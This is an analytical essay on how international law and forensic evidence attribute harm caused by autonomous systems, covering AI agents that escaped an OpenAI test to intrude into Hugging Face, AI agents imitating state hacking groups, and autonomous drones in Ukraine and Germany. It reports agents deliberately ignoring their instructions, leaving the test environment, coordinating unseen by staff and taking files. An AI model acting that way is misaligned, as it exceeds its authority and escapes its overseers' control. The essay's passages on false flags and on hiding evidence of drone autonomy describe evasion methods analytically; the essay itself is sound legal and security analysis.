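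If a military cyber command had been running the test, its conduct would be attributed to the state under Article 4 of the International Law Commission's articles. Under Article 7, the same applies even when a state organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions. The rule exists because a government could otherwise escape responsibility by pointing to orders that its soldiers had ignored.

Article 7 fits software slightly awkwardly. It requires that the organ was acting in its official capacity, which excludes a soldier who robs a shop while on leave, but a program has no private capacity. The agents at OpenAI were still trying to pass the test that the company had set, so the argument that agents stop acting officially when they abandon their task for a plan of their own would not cover them. It also seems more natural to treat the agents as equipment that the organ was using. Article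 4 is then enough, and there is no need to ask whether a program can disobey.

Contractors are a much harder case. Suppose a defence ministry pays a company to test its agents, and they escape. The company is not a state organ, so Article 8 applies unless the law has given it governmental powers. The commission's commentary says that a state which gives lawful instructions to private parties does not generally take on the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. The ministry would be responsible if it had effective control over the operation, but it is doubtful that even the company had that. At OpenAI the agents were assigning work to each other and the staff did not know that the operation existed, so there may have been nobody in effective control.

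Under Article 11, a state can also become responsible for an act by adopting it afterwards. A ministry would come close to adopting the intrusion if it defended it and kept the stolen files, but not if it shut the agents down and apologised.

### The duty to prevent harm

A state may be at fault even if the attack was not its own act. In 1946 mines in the Corfu Channel, off Albania, damaged two British warships and killed more than forty sailors. The International Court of Justice never determined who had laid them, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the mines and had given no warning. The court held that states must not knowingly allow their territory to be used against the rights of other states. It also let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence, since Albania controlled the territory where better evidence would have been found.

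This is attractive for autonomous attacks because the victim need not prove who sent the machine or why. But the victim must show what the host government knew, and in July 2026 it was OpenAI's staff who had the warnings. A government that had heard nothing from the company would have a good defence until somebody told it, and would then have to act. States also disagree over how far the duty binds them in cyberspace. In 2015 a UN group of experts listed a version of it among voluntary norms, and Israel and other states have doubted that it is a binding rule there.

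### Whether an accident can be an armed attack

Copying data and code, as the agents did at Hugging Face, would not normally count as a use of force. A blackout that killed hospital patients might well count as one, which would raise the question of whether it matters that nobody intended it.

The law of state responsibility has no general requirement of intent or fault. Whether either is needed depends on the rule that the state has broken, and the UN Charter does not specify whether force has to be deliberate. Most of the experts behind the Tallinn Manual 2.0 thought that only the scale and effects of a cyber operation determine whether it is an armed attack, and that intention is irrelevant. On their view, espionage that accidentally wrecked a power grid could count as an armed attack.

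The International Court of Justice has given some support to the opposite view. In the Oil Platforms case of 2003, the United States relied partly on the fact that a mine had struck a US-flagged ship in the Persian Gulf. The court noted a lack of proof that whoever laid the mine specifically intended to harm that ship or other American vessels. Lawyers dispute how much legal weight this remark has, but it would help a government whose agents had entered the wrong network by mistake.

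Necessity may matter more in practice than either view. A state may use force in self-defence only if it needs to. If the agents' owner has admitted the error and switched them off, there is little left to defend against, however large the damage was. This gives the victim a legal reason to hold back, if it believes the explanation.

### Three accidents at sea

Legal scholars have explored these problems by imagining accidents with armed autonomous submarines that a state has deployed to respond to attacks without waiting for orders.

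In one scenario, the submarines malfunction, mistake two foreign warships passing lawfully along the coast for attackers, and sink them. If the Charter imposes strict liability, the state has broken the law however careful it was. On another reading, an honest and reasonable mistake about the facts is not a breach. The United States suggested a rule like this after the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, and several other governments, including Britain, France and Japan, seemed to agree. The result would then depend on how well the state had built and tested the submarines, and it makes sense to put the burden of proof on that state, since it has the records.

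In another, a second state has secretly corrupted the data used to train the submarines, which then fire on a third country's naval base and on a cruise ship with a thousand passengers. The owner may be innocent if its security was reasonable, while the saboteur may be responsible for the attack if it could foresee the result. But the third country can see only whose missiles hit it. The owner would have to contact that country at once and probably open its systems to inspection, which would be difficult for a navy that has just discovered its fleet was sabotaged.

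In the last scenario, two states' submarines meet just outside territorial waters. One group uses sonar to examine the other, which jams the sonar. The first group treats jamming as hostile and fires warning shots, and the second answers with missiles. No machine has malfunctioned or been sabotaged, and each has done roughly what its makers intended. The states might plead force majeure, the legal excuse for unforeseen events beyond a state's control. That plea might have worked when such vessels were rare, but a state that deploys them now should expect them to meet.

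In all three, the owner's best defence is careful preparation. Before anyone deploys a system, one proposal would require very high confidence in its performance, attempts by friendly hackers to subvert it, and trials against other autonomous systems. A state with OpenAI's record in June and July would struggle to meet even an ordinary standard of reasonableness. OpenAI had seen its agents break out of bounds, and it restarted the tests within two days of repairing the service.

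The Hugging Face case also differs from the scenarios because OpenAI's agents knew they had no authority to attack anyone outside the test. The submarines had authority to use force and, in at least the first two scenarios, were wrong about the facts. A defence of honest mistake does not fit an agent that understood its instructions and decided to ignore them. Only the people who thought the test environment would contain the agents could plead a mistake, and it is unclear whether the law would accept a mistake about one's own machine rather than about an enemy.

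### Whether the law has a gap

The best argument that existing rules suffice is that international law has long held states responsible when their mines drift, their missiles miss or their soldiers disobey. Malik and colleagues' case for starting from Article 4 is part of this argument. If lawyers said that autonomous agents had opened a gap in the law, governments would have good reason to exploit it. They could field aggressive systems and disown whatever went wrong by claiming that the machine had made its own decision.

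Those who see a gap can accept all of this and reply that it settles only whose act it was. A state is responsible only if the act was also a breach, which depends on a standard of care that states have never agreed on, and there is hardly any state practice to go on. Strict liability and reasonable mistake give opposite answers in the malfunction scenario, so during a crisis two governments could each sincerely believe that the law was on its side. The rules also work best for state organs, but the agents that escaped in 2026 belonged to a private company, and no government controlled them.

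Those who see a gap seem to have the stronger argument on how careful a state has to be with its own agents, and on who is responsible for a private company's agents when nobody in government was directing them.

Using strict liability to fill the gap would have the large advantage that the victim would have to prove only whose machine it was, not intent, which even investigators with the agents' written reasoning found hard to establish. But it would also discourage owners from admitting responsibility. OpenAI announced its responsibility a day after it found the link. A government that expected automatic liability or retaliation might well keep quiet, particularly if it thought the victim would never find out on its own.

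## An experiment in which AI agents imitated five state hacking groups

OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face intrusion, but states almost never admit to hacking, so analysts usually have to compare an attack with earlier ones to identify the attacker. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2026) reported that AI agents could copy the habits of state hacking groups and announced the "collapse" of attribution by tradecraft, but its experiment supports a weaker conclusion.

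### How analysts recognise a group

In 2018 Talos, Cisco's security research arm, listed what analysts compare when they attribute an attack: the attacker's methods, choice of victims and infrastructure, the traces left on victims' machines, and the malware. Attackers can easily change a server address, so analysts have come to rely more on profiles of attackers' tradecraft, which they assume is harder to change.

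The best-known public source of such profiles is ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of hacking methods and the groups that reportedly use them. A method is good evidence against a group only if few others use it. Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero found in *From IOCs to Group Profiles* (2025) that only 34 percent of the groups in ATT&CK had a technique that no other listed group used. Even after they added data from other sources, 64 percent of groups had no unique behaviour. Van der Horst, Kho and colleagues interviewed 20 experts and studied ransomware incident reports for *High Stakes, Low Certainty* (2025), and found that the clues experts trust most were often too general to identify a gang.

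A combination of common methods can still be distinctive, much as a common first name and a common surname can make a rare full name. In Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero's data, the average similarity between groups was only 0.07, where 1 would mean identical. The statistical analysis in *To Change Or To Stick* (2024) also found very little overlap in the methods that groups tended to combine. Some of this difference may arise because analysts have seen different parts of what each group does. MITRE (2020) relies largely on public reports and acknowledges that most incidents never become public.

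Six years before the experiment, MITRE also advised against attributing an attack from ATT&CK techniques alone, because many groups share them.

### The false evidence in Olympic Destroyer

A false flag is an operation made to look like someone else's work. On 9 February 2018, malware known as Olympic Destroyer struck the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. The Games' website went down, so people could not print their tickets, and the Wi-Fi failed for reporters at the opening ceremony.

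Analysts soon had several suspects. Talos noted that a file name and an unusual method of wiping large files resembled those in malware from Lazarus, a North Korean group. The security company Intezer found that 18.5 percent of the code overlapped with a Chinese group's tool, but this was weak evidence because that tool was based on the free program Mimikatz. Intezer also found a function that had previously appeared only in a second Chinese group's malware. Other features resembled NotPetya. Within five days, Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) reported a suspected false flag and named no culprit.

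The strongest clue pointed to Lazarus. Programs built with Microsoft's programming tools contain a hidden record of the components that went into them. Security Affairs reported that the record in Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component perfectly matched one from Lazarus malware and no other file known to the Russian security company Kaspersky. Kaspersky's researchers thought this was too good to be true. They explained in Securelist's *The devil's in the Rich header* that the record described a program built with much older tools than the attackers had used, so somebody must have copied it from Lazarus. They also found a version, apparently compiled less than two hours after the attack on hotels in Pyeongchang, that still had its genuine record, probably because the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to replace it.

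Exposing the forgery weakened the case against Lazarus but did not identify anyone else. Kaspersky's Vitaly Kamluk was certain that the attackers had planted the fingerprint but did not know who they were, according to SBS. The 2020 indictment over NotPetya also covered Olympic Destroyer, and the US Department of Justice accused two of the six Russian officers of developing components of both. According to Alston Privacy, the indictment also alleged that the hackers had designed Olympic Destroyer to look like the work of Lazarus. Britain attributed the attacks to the officers' unit "with high confidence", according to Silicon UK's *US DoJ Charges Six Russian GRU Officers For Cyberattacks*. The department thanked several foreign governments, Britain's intelligence services and companies including Google and Cisco, so its case presumably rested on much more than the malware.

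A false flag can be useful even if it doesn't fool intelligence services. The Cipher Brief suggests that the aim may be to undermine public confidence in attribution, and thereby weaken the political will to respond. Talos worried that a guilty state could quote mistaken analysts in its own defence.

### Five profiles and twenty attacks

The forgers of Olympic Destroyer had to know Lazarus's malware in detail. Balassone and colleagues tested whether an AI model could imitate a hacking group from its public profile. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a description based on the group's ATT&CK page, then had it attack a simulated network that another AI agent had spent half an hour securing.

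One network imitated a technology company's and had about 20 computers. The other, a military intelligence exercise, had about 15, split between a hospital and a government agency. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or a smaller model, alias2-mini. The combinations of five profiles, two networks and two defenders made 20 runs of about six hours each. On each network, the operators gave every attacker the same starting point and goals so that only the profile differed.

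All ten attacks on the business network ended in compromise, while the defenders held the military network all ten times, if one draw counts as holding it. Balassone and colleagues attribute the difference to the barriers inside the military network, since neither the profile nor the defending model changed the result. One of the ten compromises did not meet their own rule, which required the attacker to take at least three machines or control the network's central accounts system. In that case, an agent posing as Sandworm took two machines on the business network and got no further. They counted it as a successful defence when another agent took two machines on the military network after the defender's session had ended.

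The attackers all began in much the same way, by scanning the network and guessing passwords. In eight of the ten business runs, they also took over the defenders' tool for managing computers and used it to issue commands, although no profile included instructions to do this. Behaviour specific to a profile appeared mainly after an agent had got deep into the network.

### What the matching scores measure

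Balassone and colleagues measured the imitation by precision, the share of the methods they observed that also appear in the group's profile. These are the results for the business network:

| Profile | State linked to the group | Methods observed | Methods also in the profile | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT29 | Russia | 41 | 33 | 80% |
| APT28 | Russia | 45 | 32 | 71% |
| APT41 | China | 42 | 27 | 64% |
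| Sandworm | Russia | 42 | 25 | 60% |
| Lazarus | North Korea | 38 | 21 | 55% |

Recall, the share of the profile's methods that the agent used, was much lower. It ranged from 4 to 34 percent across all 20 runs, even excluding methods the agent had no chance to use in the simulated networks. An agent can get high precision by using very few methods. If it used only three, and every group used all three, its precision would be 100 percent for every group.

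The precision scores therefore need a baseline, such as how well the agent posing as APT29 matched the page for Lazarus, or how an agent with no profile would have scored. Balassone and colleagues report neither. Their appendix suggests that this matters, because it lists at least ten methods that are in all five groups' profiles and that the agents used under every profile. These methods raise the score whichever group the agent is posing as. The researchers also scored the agents against the same ATT&CK pages they had used to write the instructions, so the scores partly measure how well Claude follows directions.

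ATT&CK techniques are also broad categories, so two groups can use the same technique in different ways. An analyst who knows a group well looks at those finer details, and in them the agents resembled each other more than they resembled the groups. The agents ran the same scans with the same tools, built no malware of their own, did not encrypt the channels they used to control machines and did not cover their tracks. Olympic Destroyer's makers had planted their best false evidence in the malware, which the agents did not try to imitate.

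### No analyst took part

Balassone and colleagues infer from the precision scores that the imitations could be "plausibly mistaken for the real groups". Nobody tested this by showing the attacks to an analyst and asking which group was responsible, and the AI defenders only had to protect the network.

Two of the paper's conclusions are hard to reconcile. According to the abstract, the imitation is good enough to pass for the real thing. According to the discussion, the agents' behaviour bears "little resemblance to their assigned profiles" and is "too generic" for defenders to tell the groups apart. A government might blame an innocent state if the imitations were good, but it would have nobody to blame if the attacks were generic.

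The results fit the generic account better, but the agents may have behaved alike because they all ran on one model in one software framework. Taking over the management tool also depended on passwords that the exercise's designers had preset and the defenders had failed to change. A preliminary check with a different framework reproduced distinctive behaviour for two of the five profiles. A shared style might help investigators recognise which AI tool an attacker had used. If the attacker ran Claude through Anthropic's service, Anthropic would also have records, as it did for GTG-1002, but a model run on the attacker's own computers would leave no provider records.

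The paper declares no competing interests, but seven of its eleven authors are affiliated with Alias Robotics, which makes both the attacking framework and alias2-mini, a model it says it supplies to "nation-states and defenders". Another author is from the company that provided the simulated networks, and two are from the group behind the framework used in the preliminary check. These organisations stand to gain if people take AI attackers seriously, and the paper should have disclosed that. Their interests do not make the results wrong, and some results are unflattering to Alias Robotics. On the business network, alias2-mini lost an average of 9.8 machines per run, against 4.6 for Opus.

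The paper's strongest argument is that AI could make it easier to imitate a hacking group. MITRE developed ATT&CK partly so that defenders could rehearse against imitations of real groups, and skilled teams have staged such exercises for years. If a model can produce a passable imitation from a few pages of instructions, many more people can try. It is still unclear whether they would fool anyone. A better test would give analysts a mixture of real intrusions, AI imitations, and attacks by AI agents given no profile to imitate, and count how often the analysts blamed the wrong group.

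### How much a copied method should change the odds

An example with invented numbers shows how imitation affects the evidence. Suppose two suspects, A and B, are at first equally likely to have carried out an attack. Investigators then find that the attacker used a method that A uses in 80 percent of its attacks and B in 10 percent. Out of 100 attacks by each, 80 of A's and 10 of B's would show the method, so the probability that A did it is 80 out of 90, or 89 percent.

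Now suppose that B has learned to imitate A and uses the method in 60 percent of its attacks. The method then appears in 80 attacks by A and 60 by B, so the probability that A carried out an attack using it falls to 57 percent. A is still the more likely attacker, but a government would be reckless to retaliate on those odds.

The fall depends more on how often B imitates A than on whether it can. For B's figure to reach 60 percent, B would have to copy A in about five attacks out of seven, assuming that it then uses the method as often as A does. If B copied A in only one attack out of ten, its figure would be 17 percent and the probability of A would still be 82 percent. Balassone and colleagues' experiment provides evidence about what an imitator could do, but not about how often states would choose to do it.

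Easy imitation could also add suspects. If a third suspect, C, were as likely as the others at first and imitated A as often as B does, the probability that A was responsible would drop to 40 percent. This would matter if individuals could pass for state groups, although most individuals would be much less likely suspects to begin with.

Other evidence can restore much of the lost confidence in an attribution. In the example with two suspects, where 60 percent of B's attacks show the method, investigators might also find a clue that appears in half of A's attacks and a tenth of B's. Of the 80 attacks by A that show the method, 40 would also have the clue, compared with 6 of the 60 by B. The probability that A is responsible would rise to 40 out of 46, or 87 percent, almost what it was before B learned to imitate A.

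This works only if the clue is independent of the method, meaning that B's decision to copy the method does not also make the clue more likely. Several clues in Olympic Destroyer failed this test. The file name, the wiping routine and the build record all pointed to Lazarus, but if one forger planted all three, they were not independent evidence.

### Evidence that is harder to copy

The best independent clues come from outside the attack. Slides for DARPA's *Enhanced Attribution*, a Pentagon research programme, show infrastructure, financial records, intercepted communications and human sources as separate streams of evidence that investigators should connect. An AI agent that copies a group's methods does not thereby gain access to the group's servers or payment accounts, or create intercepted calls in which its officers discuss the attack. Herbert Lin, in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber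 Incidents* (2016), added history and geopolitics to the list. A payment or an intercepted order can also help show who was ultimately responsible, which hacking methods can hardly do.

Attackers can fake some of this too. They can break into another group's servers or route payments through a third country, and the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion worked entirely from other people's machines and accounts. But each added deception takes effort and creates another chance of a mistake, such as leaving the genuine build record in the sample. An agent working from a public profile can copy only what analysts have published. An intelligence service may know habits of the real group that never appeared in ATT&CK, and notice that they are missing.

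The evidence least vulnerable to imitation is often the hardest to publish. Talos observed that organisations with intercepts or human sources may be the least willing to share them, because doing so could expose how they got the information. If AI makes published evidence about tradecraft less convincing, a government may still know who attacked it but find it harder to persuade allies who have not seen the secret evidence. The accused state would also find it easier to claim that someone had used AI to frame it.

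## The Zaporizhzhia drone strike of 2026 and how wreckage can show that a machine chose the target

On 6 July 2026, a drone exploded beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front line. Ukrainian officials blamed Russia the same day, and nobody seriously doubted that Russia had sent it. It took longer to establish whether a person had been steering the drone. On 24 August, The New York Times published evidence that nobody had, the best of which came from an unencrypted computer that Ukrainian examiners had recovered.

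### The strike of 6 July

The first reports treated the strike as one more attack on a city that Russia was hitting almost daily. РБК-Україна's *Росія вдарила по заправці у Запоріжжі, є загиблі і поранені* ("Russia hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, there are dead and wounded") cited the head of the regional administration, who reported two dead and nine wounded, including an eight-year-old boy. The article did not mention AI. The death toll later rose to three: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

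The drone was a Molniya, a Russian attack drone that looks like a model aeroplane. Three days earlier Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, had warned that Russia was using an autonomous version in large numbers around Zaporizhzhia. Conventional drone detectors might give no warning of this version, according to *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026). Many of those detectors detect the radio link between a drone and its pilot.

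According to the Ukrainian account, as summarised by the independent Russian news site The Insider, operators had sent the drone to a particular petrol station, and software trained to recognise propane tanks was supposed to pick the target in the last stretch of the flight. The drone failed to get round a nearby building and never reached the tanks. *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) says it crashed into a wall and exploded.

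### What each piece of evidence supports

Meduza, another independent Russian outlet, listed the newspaper's evidence. The examiners found cameras on the drones but no antennas for communicating with an operator. This is good evidence that nobody was flying the drones by radio, because a camera that cannot transmit its pictures is useful only to something on board. But the cameras may have been used only for navigation. Both armies also fly drones that a pilot steers through a thin optical fibre. Those don't need a radio antenna either, although the fibre and its spool would normally leave traces in the wreckage.

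The drone that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. This is the evidence that most clearly concerns the fatal flight and not just the type of drone. It makes a live video link by radio very unlikely, but a much simpler drone following a fixed route to a set of coordinates can also fly without transmitting.

The drones contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots that costs a few hundred dollars. It is powerful enough to recognise objects in live video, so the drones could have chosen their own targets. The computer could also have kept the drones on targets that an operator had picked, which both armies already use machine vision to do on a large scale. That explanation fits badly with the missing antenna, since the operator would have to see the target first.

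The computer also held images of the terrain, which the drone could compare with the ground below to stay on course. Cruise missiles have navigated in a similar way for decades, and nobody says they choose their own targets. If anything, the images are evidence of human planning, because somebody had to decide where the drone was going and load the right ones.

The remaining evidence, the code, is the most important to the argument. The examiners said it showed what kinds of object the software had been trained to recognise and attack. A drone flying to fixed coordinates does not need to recognise kinds of object. Without the code, the investigators could have shown that nobody was steering the drone, but they would have struggled to show that it was choosing a target.

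Even the code shows only what the drone was built to do. To learn what it did in its last seconds, examiners would need a log or the final frames from its camera, and neither Meduza nor The Insider mentions either. The crash doesn't settle the question, because the drone could have hit that building whether it had locked on to the tanks or was still following its route. It seems very likely that no person was steering, and likely that the software was meant to make the final choice of target. It is less certain that the software had made that choice before the drone hit the wall.

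### What rests on Ukraine's word

Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two drones, and the reporters photographed the module inside each. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the modules were Jetson Orins. Outsiders seem to have checked little else. The accounts of the radio silence, the stored images, the meaning of the code and the operators' plan all come from the Ukrainian side.

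It is also unclear which drone the readable computer came from. Meduza says it came from the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, but The Insider describes modules from other Russian drones, and the wreckage of the fatal one does not appear in The New York Times's article. If the code came from a different drone, the finding about 6 July depends on both drones having run the same software. That is a reasonable assumption for drones of the same type in the same campaign. But Ukraine says Russia had been testing these systems in Zaporizhzhia since May, so the software may have changed from one drone to the next.

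Ukraine had reasons to publicise the story, because it puts pressure on Western governments to stop chips reaching Russia. But a scandal over such weapons could also harm Ukraine, whose own forces are testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently, as the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov acknowledged.

The timing also supports Ukraine's account. Its examiners had found similar wreckage before 6 July, and Beskrestnov's warning came before the deaths. An article in sUAS News (2026) described interceptions in late June, seven weeks before The New York Times's story. The article reads partly like an advertisement for the interceptors, and its sources are also Ukrainian, but it would be odd for them to invent the weapon before there was a scandal to link it to.

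Based on preliminary data, the same article named Russia's 50th Separate Unmanned Systems Brigade as an operator of the new drones. The unit's identity hardly matters for state responsibility under Article 4, but it would matter to a prosecutor looking for a commander. The prosecutor would also need evidence that this brigade launched this particular drone.

### What people had decided before launch

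In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) asks who intended the deaths, answers that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", and argues that rules built around individual intent are inadequate for weapons like this.

That describes the division of labour fairly well, but people still made many of the decisions. Somebody trained the software to look for propane tanks, and somebody, quite possibly in a different organisation, chose the petrol station, loaded the route and launched an armed drone at a city. The machine only picked an object once it arrived. That choice may not have killed anyone, since the three people died after the drone failed to clear a building, which could also happen to a drone without AI.

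Anyone who attacks a city petrol station with explosives can expect people to be there. Unless the station was a legitimate military target, attacking it was unlawful regardless of which part the software selected, and a prosecutor could build a case on the decisions made before launch. This strike is therefore a weaker example of a gap in the law than commentators suggest.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz's argument is stronger when soldiers launch a drone into a real battle area and it attacks a civilian vehicle after misidentifying it as military. The case would then depend entirely on what the drone's sensors detected, which Castellanos-Jankiewicz says nobody can verify afterwards if the drone was flying without a link. That is slightly overstated, because a drone could save its last images and the other side could recover them, but its makers have little reason to give it that ability.

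### How a more careful attacker could have hidden it

The examiners were lucky twice. Some of the drones had failed to explode and stayed largely intact, and nobody had encrypted the computer.

Encryption alone would have kept the examiners from reading the list of targets, which was their best evidence. They would still have had a silent drone with a camera and a capable computer, which is enough to suspect autonomy. They might eventually have decrypted the list, because a drone that starts up without a password has to carry the key somewhere inside, and a laboratory with an intact computer can look for it. But if the key is in a well-protected chip, extracting it could take months or prove impossible.

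Memory that erases itself would be worse for investigators, because there would be nothing left to decrypt. Designers could get much the same effect by loading the software into memory that loses its contents when the battery fails. An erasing mechanism can malfunction like anything else on a cheap drone, and one failure among hundreds of launches might expose the whole type. An empty memory would look suspicious, but an army has good reasons to protect the software of an ordinary guided drone too.

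If every drone had exploded and destroyed its computer, the only evidence would have been the radio silence and any surviving fragments. Examiners might have recognised a piece of the Nvidia board, but they could not have distinguished a drone that picks its target from one that flies to preset coordinates.

A drone with a switchable mode is probably the hardest case. If the Molniya had carried an antenna and let its operator either steer it or leave it to the software, the code alone could not have shown examiners which mode it was in on 6 July. They would have needed a flight log or a radio recording from the time of the strike. Even a recorded signal would not prove that the pilot chose the target, since he or she might have handed control to the software in the last few seconds. The owner of such a drone could say that a person approved the strike if accused of letting the machine act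 alone, and blame the machine if a person was accused.

Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) warns that weapons without a data link may leave few operator logs or video feeds, which would make it harder to determine who was responsible. This is right about the attacker's records, but victims rarely see those anyway. An autonomous drone has to carry its instructions into enemy territory, whereas a piloted drone doesn't need to store the pilot's choice of target. The victims in Zaporizhzhia therefore learned more about what the attackers were looking for than they would have from the wreckage of a piloted drone.

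Evidence can also come from the people who write the software. The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) reported that a Russian group had used Claude Code to try to develop a fully autonomous swarm of kamikaze drones. Records like these can show what developers want a weapon to do before there is any wreckage, but they don't show who wrote the software in the Molniya.

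### The Ukrainian test of 2024

Ukraine may have used autonomous drones to kill people two years before the strike in Zaporizhzhia. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone manufacturer, made the claim to New Scientist at a press event in June 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, the test involved ten quadcopters near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in 2024. The drones were to fly three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, dev.ua reported, and then switch to a "Terminator mode" in which software would search for targets by itself.

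The ten drones sent back no video, so nobody could watch what they did. People later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". That survey might establish that the soldiers were dead, but this was one of the most heavily contested parts of the front, and a picture taken afterwards would not necessarily show whether these drones or other weapons were responsible.

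Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Ukraine officially forbids AI to control the final stage of an attack on people, so officials have a reason to stay quiet even if the story is true. Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in showing that his drones work, but if he wanted to advertise this one, he might have claimed more than two soldiers and a truck. His company has not repeated the trial, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*.

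In the Zaporizhzhia strike, the deaths are certain, but the examiners had to infer the machine's role. In the 2024 test, someone on the launching side says plainly that the machine chose its target, but there is almost no independent evidence of whom it killed.

The test also suggests that a ban would be hard to police. If Russia and Ukraine had agreed in 2024 that no machine would select human targets, the Russians who found the bodies would have had little reason to suspect a breach, and might have learned of it two years later from a British magazine. Schelling's limits work because both sides can see when somebody crosses them, but a person watching a drone from a distance usually cannot tell whether it is acting on its own.

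### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The evidence for an earlier candidate for the first autonomous killing is even weaker. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that forces allied to the UN-recognised government had pursued the retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar in 2020. The panel said that armed drones or lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter, had hunted the troops down, but it did not specify which. It added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

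The panel did not identify anyone whom a Kargu-2 had killed, or show that one had been in autonomous mode during an attack, though many news reports took its account to mean that a robot had killed people on its own. The panel's "or" also leaves open the possibility that piloted drones caused the casualties. The manufacturer, STM, said afterwards that the Kargu-2 could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed the button.

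The panel's main job was to monitor an arms embargo, so it only had to show that the Kargu-2 had reached Libya. An operator can also fly the drone by remote control, so neither its presence nor its wreckage would show whether it had been operating autonomously. Autonomous attacks on people may have happened in Libya, but the report did not prove that they did.

### Why the Nvidia computer does not identify the attacker

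The Jetson Orin helped show what the Molniya could do, but it was almost worthless as evidence of who had launched it. Nvidia, an American company, said that it did not sell the module in Russia, but that other companies resold it widely and it could not track where each module went. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) also noted that the computer was available through resale markets.

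Trade restrictions have not changed this much. On 12 August Ukraine's military intelligence reported finding the same module in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M. Its markings dated it to March 2025, when sweeping Western export restrictions were already in force. According to The Insider, Ukrainian authorities estimate that about 60 percent of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through China. An investigator who traced only the parts would have had as much reason to suspect the United States or China as Russia.

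Like Mimikatz, the Jetson Orin is weak evidence of who used it, because almost anyone can get one. Investigators may be able to use a serial number to trace the module to its first distributor, and perhaps to a reseller who broke export rules, but they can lose track of it wherever someone resold it without keeping a record. The date of manufacture does show that nobody assembled the weapon before then.

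Investigators can learn more from how the parts were assembled. The Molniya's airframe is recognisable, and wiring or software can match earlier wreckage, much as analysts use a tradecraft profile to link one intrusion to another. Even a perfect match would not rule out that someone else had captured the drone and used it. In Zaporizhzhia this was only a theoretical worry, because Russia was already attacking the city several times a week. Investigators have no such context when a drone turns up in a country at peace, as one did at Leipzig airport.

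## The Leipzig airport drone and the unexplained flights over Europe

Leipzig/Halle airport in eastern Germany handles freight for DHL and supplies for NATO, and Ukrainian Antonov cargo aircraft regularly fly weapons out of it. On the evening of 4 August 2026, a drone carrying explosives hit one of these aircraft and fell to the ground without detonating. Four weeks later Germany publicly blamed Russia. By then Germany had the drone, the explosives, DNA and the names of suspects. European governments had much less evidence about most of the unexplained drone flights reported since 2024, and they had publicly blamed Russia for hardly any of them.

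### From 4 August to 1 September

Airport cameras recorded the drone flying straight at the Antonov and striking its wing at about 7.30 pm, according to a Die Zeit report summarised in *Explosive drone at Leipzig airport* (Ripper, 2026). No security system detected it. An airport bus driver found the drone four hours later and put his foot on it. The explosives had apparently come loose and lay some distance away. German media put the charge at about 600 grams and said it included Semtex. *Armed drone found at Leipzig Airport* (2026), an analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW, reports that the aircraft was carrying ammunition that had arrived from France.

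Accounts differ on why the bomb did not go off. OSW thought a faulty detonator was most likely, while the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026) reported that the firing mechanism had been disconnected. If the impact shook the mechanism loose, the incident was a failed attempt to destroy an aircraft, but it might have been a threat if somebody disconnected the mechanism beforehand. The federal prosecutor, who took over the case on 6 August, found sufficient evidence that someone had intended an explosion.

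ComplexDiscovery's *Germany names Russia for the Leipzig drone* traces how other parts of the story changed from week to week. The prosecutor said that a DHL freighter had hit an object in the air near the airport, presumably a second drone. Journalists then reported that an examination of the damage had ruled out a bird, but a week later they reported that the object probably was a bird. The newspaper Bild linked DNA on the drone to an incendiary parcel that had started a fire at the airport's DHL centre in 2024, but other outlets contradicted this within a day. On 14 August police found another damaged drone a few kilometres away, with traces of the military explosive hexogen, but investigators later doubted that it was part of the same attack, according to TWZ's *Germany Formally Accuses Russia Of Attempted Drone Strike*. If Germany had accused Russia in the first ten days, it might have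 relied on a drone collision and a DNA match that later reports contradicted.

About a week after the attack, American officials were privately telling reporters that Russia was behind it, while Berlin named nobody, according to The Guardian's *US intelligence ‘believes Russia was behind Leipzig airport drone bomb’* (2026). On 26 August an American official told ABC News that the drone's design and explosives were characteristic of the GRU. LB.ua reported that the Americans had drawn up their assessment jointly with the German security services, so outsiders could not tell how much of the evidence was independent, as with the statements on NotPetya.

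### A pilot on the mobile network

No published evidence suggests that the drone chose its own target. According to Il Foglio's *The Leipzig drone and Germany’s strategy against hybrid warfare from the air* (2026), investigators found a 5G router and two SIM cards on it and believed that somebody had controlled it over the mobile phone network. Der Spiegel's reconstruction, summarised in InternetUA's *Атака на українські Ан-124 у Німеччині* (2026) ("Attack on Ukrainian An-124s in Germany"), instead mentions SIM cards on the drone found on 14 August, and lists a camera and a Wi-Fi router on the one that hit the Antonov. Police also found an antenna in woods near the airport, which may have strengthened the control signal.

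A pilot needs a camera and a data link to steer a drone from a distance. The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia had a camera but no antenna. The Leipzig drone was very probably remotely operated. Software may have helped hold it on course at the end of its flight, but there is no public evidence of this.

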